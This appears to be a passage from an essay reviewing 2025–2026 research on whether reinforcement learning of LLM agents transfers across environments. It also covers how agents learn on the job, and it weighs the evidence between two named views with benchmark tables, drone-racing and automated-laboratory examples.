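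In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in one of five environments at a time, including a web shop, a search tool and a simulated household. On average, scores in the environment used for training rose by 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger, but scores in the other four rose by only 3.3 and 3.4. Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. One environment listed the available actions at every step, and the larger model came to rely on the list. After training there, its score in the web shop, which has no such list, fell from 29 to 10.

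These results support Reed's view of trained networks. They also fit Forethought's distinction, since the same training method worked in all five environments, though models needed fresh practice in each. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in a second environment, it usually kept most of what it had learned in the first. Developers could therefore add skills one after another, which is roughly how Reed expects progress to go.

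Records also seem to affect which subjects benefit from practice in others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefited from RL in other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables mostly needed their own training. It explains that pretraining had already taught the model a lot about the first group, and RL brought this knowledge out. This favours Reed, because practice elsewhere helped most where records were already plentiful. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that practice in mathematics and code helped with both, but not with subjects that depend more on knowledge.

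*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that training a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems made one better and the other worse at many other tasks, so developers can't assume that practice will help elsewhere. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, which neither model had practised, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% after the mathematics training. The share of puzzles it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts also rose, from 34% to 51%, so the training had made it able to solve more of them. The BoxNet result supports Forethought's view.

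The most encouraging evidence for Forethought comes from Surge AI, which sells training tasks and so has an interest in the result. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, 2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks that involved no programming, and it became better at fixing software. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (*EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, 2026) trained another in a simulated customer-support company, and it improved on outside tests of tool use. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, 2026) trained a model on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on six outside coding benchmarks.

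| Practice | Test | Change in percentage points | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five small environments | The other four | 3.3 to 3.4 | Reed |
| Mathematics and code | Knowledge-heavy subjects | −0.3 | Reed |
| Office work | Fixing software | 5.8 | Forethought |
| Simulated customer support | Other uses of tools | 4.5 to 7.4 | Forethought |
| Coding tasks | Other coding benchmarks | 4.7 to 20.0 | Forethought, weakly, as the field is the same |

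The gains at Surge seem to have come from better working habits. Before training, the coding model typically built most of what the task required but missed a requirement or two. Its median failed attempt on one benchmark passed 86% of the relevant tests. After training, it checked every requirement and took care not to break the parts that already worked. Mehta and colleagues conclude that what carried over was "a way of finishing work", because the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

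One of their examples counts against Reed's claim that a model can't judge its own success. The model had to write a program that decompresses files, with no other program to compare it with. It wrote a compressor, used it to make test files, and checked that its program restored the originals. But the task came with an exact specification, which a model running a restaurant wouldn't have, and careful habits alone wouldn't tell it what customers like.

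The design of the practice setting also matters. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that practice on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, improved performance in a simulated science laboratory more than practice in a realistic household did. The helpful features were a lot of information to track and a need to plan. If realism matters so little, developers may be able to teach general skills with cheap artificial tasks, as Forethought hopes. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary RL raised scores on unfamiliar tools by only about one point, but adapting the environment to the model's recurring mistakes produced gains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large.

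### Learning on the job

If models could learn during deployment as people do, the lack of records about a job would matter much less. Dwarkesh Patel compares current models to a series of saxophone students, each of whom tries once, makes a mistake and is sent away. The teacher writes notes for the next student, who has to play from the notes alone. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does.

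Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that the notes can run to millions of words and a user can send in the same student as many times as necessary. He also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting. Greenblatt says RL could work much the same way, but that models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each one. He sees both as differences of degree, and models are improving on both.

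The best recent test of learning without existing records supports Forethought's view. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Models couldn't have learned these rules from the web, so they had to work them out over five or ten rounds. Their parameters stayed fixed, and they learned only by keeping notes or records of earlier rounds.

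| Player | Average best score | Average score over all rounds | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Best three people | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.5 |

The best-performing person improved faster and reached a higher peak score, but Opus 5.5 did better over all the rounds. The comparison favors the people, since Li and colleagues chose those with the highest peak scores. People tried more varied strategies, while models often stayed with one that partly worked.

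Keeping the full record of earlier rounds sometimes worked better than summarising it. In a game about making gems, one model summarised a single failure as a rule against many combinations, including one that would have succeeded. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did at least as well on every measure with full records as with methods that condensed them into lessons, but Claude Opus 5 scored higher with some of those methods.

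These games have fixed rules and an automatic score, which most jobs lack. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to real work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next, where its earlier experience should help. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks.

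The totals don't show how much the agents learned, though they seem to support Reed. Suppose an agent learned nothing and had the same 75% chance of passing every level it reached. It would finish all five levels in about 24% of tasks (0.75^5) and clear about 46% of all levels, which is close to the actual result. The agents may have learned nothing, or they may have learned just enough to keep up as the levels got harder. Comparing them with agents whose memory was wiped after each level would show which.

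Deployment also provides less feedback than training does. As *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) points out, a user typically judges one result and moves on. Common RL methods compare several attempts at a task, but here they have only one. An agent could make more attempts in the background, but it would have to judge them itself because the user won't. This favours Reed's view that learning from deployment will be slow, at least with current methods.

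Once an agent has learned something, though, others can use it. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed parameters stored what they learned from feedback, and these stores also helped other models. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that RL can teach a model to use such stored experience better. Patel thinks that pooling what all the copies of a model learn at work could cause an intelligence explosion even without better algorithms. Reed would be right that the knowledge had to come from deployment, but millions of copies might collect it quickly.

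### Robots and laboratories

Physical skills are harder to teach in simulation, because a model can learn to exploit errors in the simulator. One solution is to vary the simulated friction, weights and delays during practice, so that the model learns to handle a range of conditions that probably includes the real ones. Another is to correct the simulator with a little real data, as researchers at the University of Zurich did for Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly by RL in simulation. In 2023 Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

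Swift's results support Forethought's view, since a small amount of real flying was enough to make a large amount of simulated practice useful. But a drone race has a clear winner and fairly simple physics. Cloth, a crowded kitchen or a nervous patient is much harder to simulate, and tasks involving them may have no clear measure of success.

The slow progress of self-driving cars supports Reed's view. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the cars with AlphaZero. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours and the cars have taken decades. Developers have to put cars on real roads to find out what they missed, and safety concerns limit how quickly they can do so.

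Automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments and return the results, could let AI systems create knowledge that isn't in any record, but the systems still have to interpret those results correctly. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making dozens of new compounds in 17 days, using robots that mixed, heated and analysed powders. Other chemists then argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none was new. This is close to the failure Reed predicts, in which a system appears to succeed because its own test is wrong. But the A-Lab had produced real samples and measurements, so outsiders could find the mistake.

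Laboratories also can't speed up every experiment. Robots can run a thousand independent one-day experiments at once, but if each experiment depends on the result of the last, the series takes almost three years. Finding out which medicines slow ageing might take 60 years, however efficiently an AI could learn from the results. Both sides of the dispute mostly agree that such delays exist.
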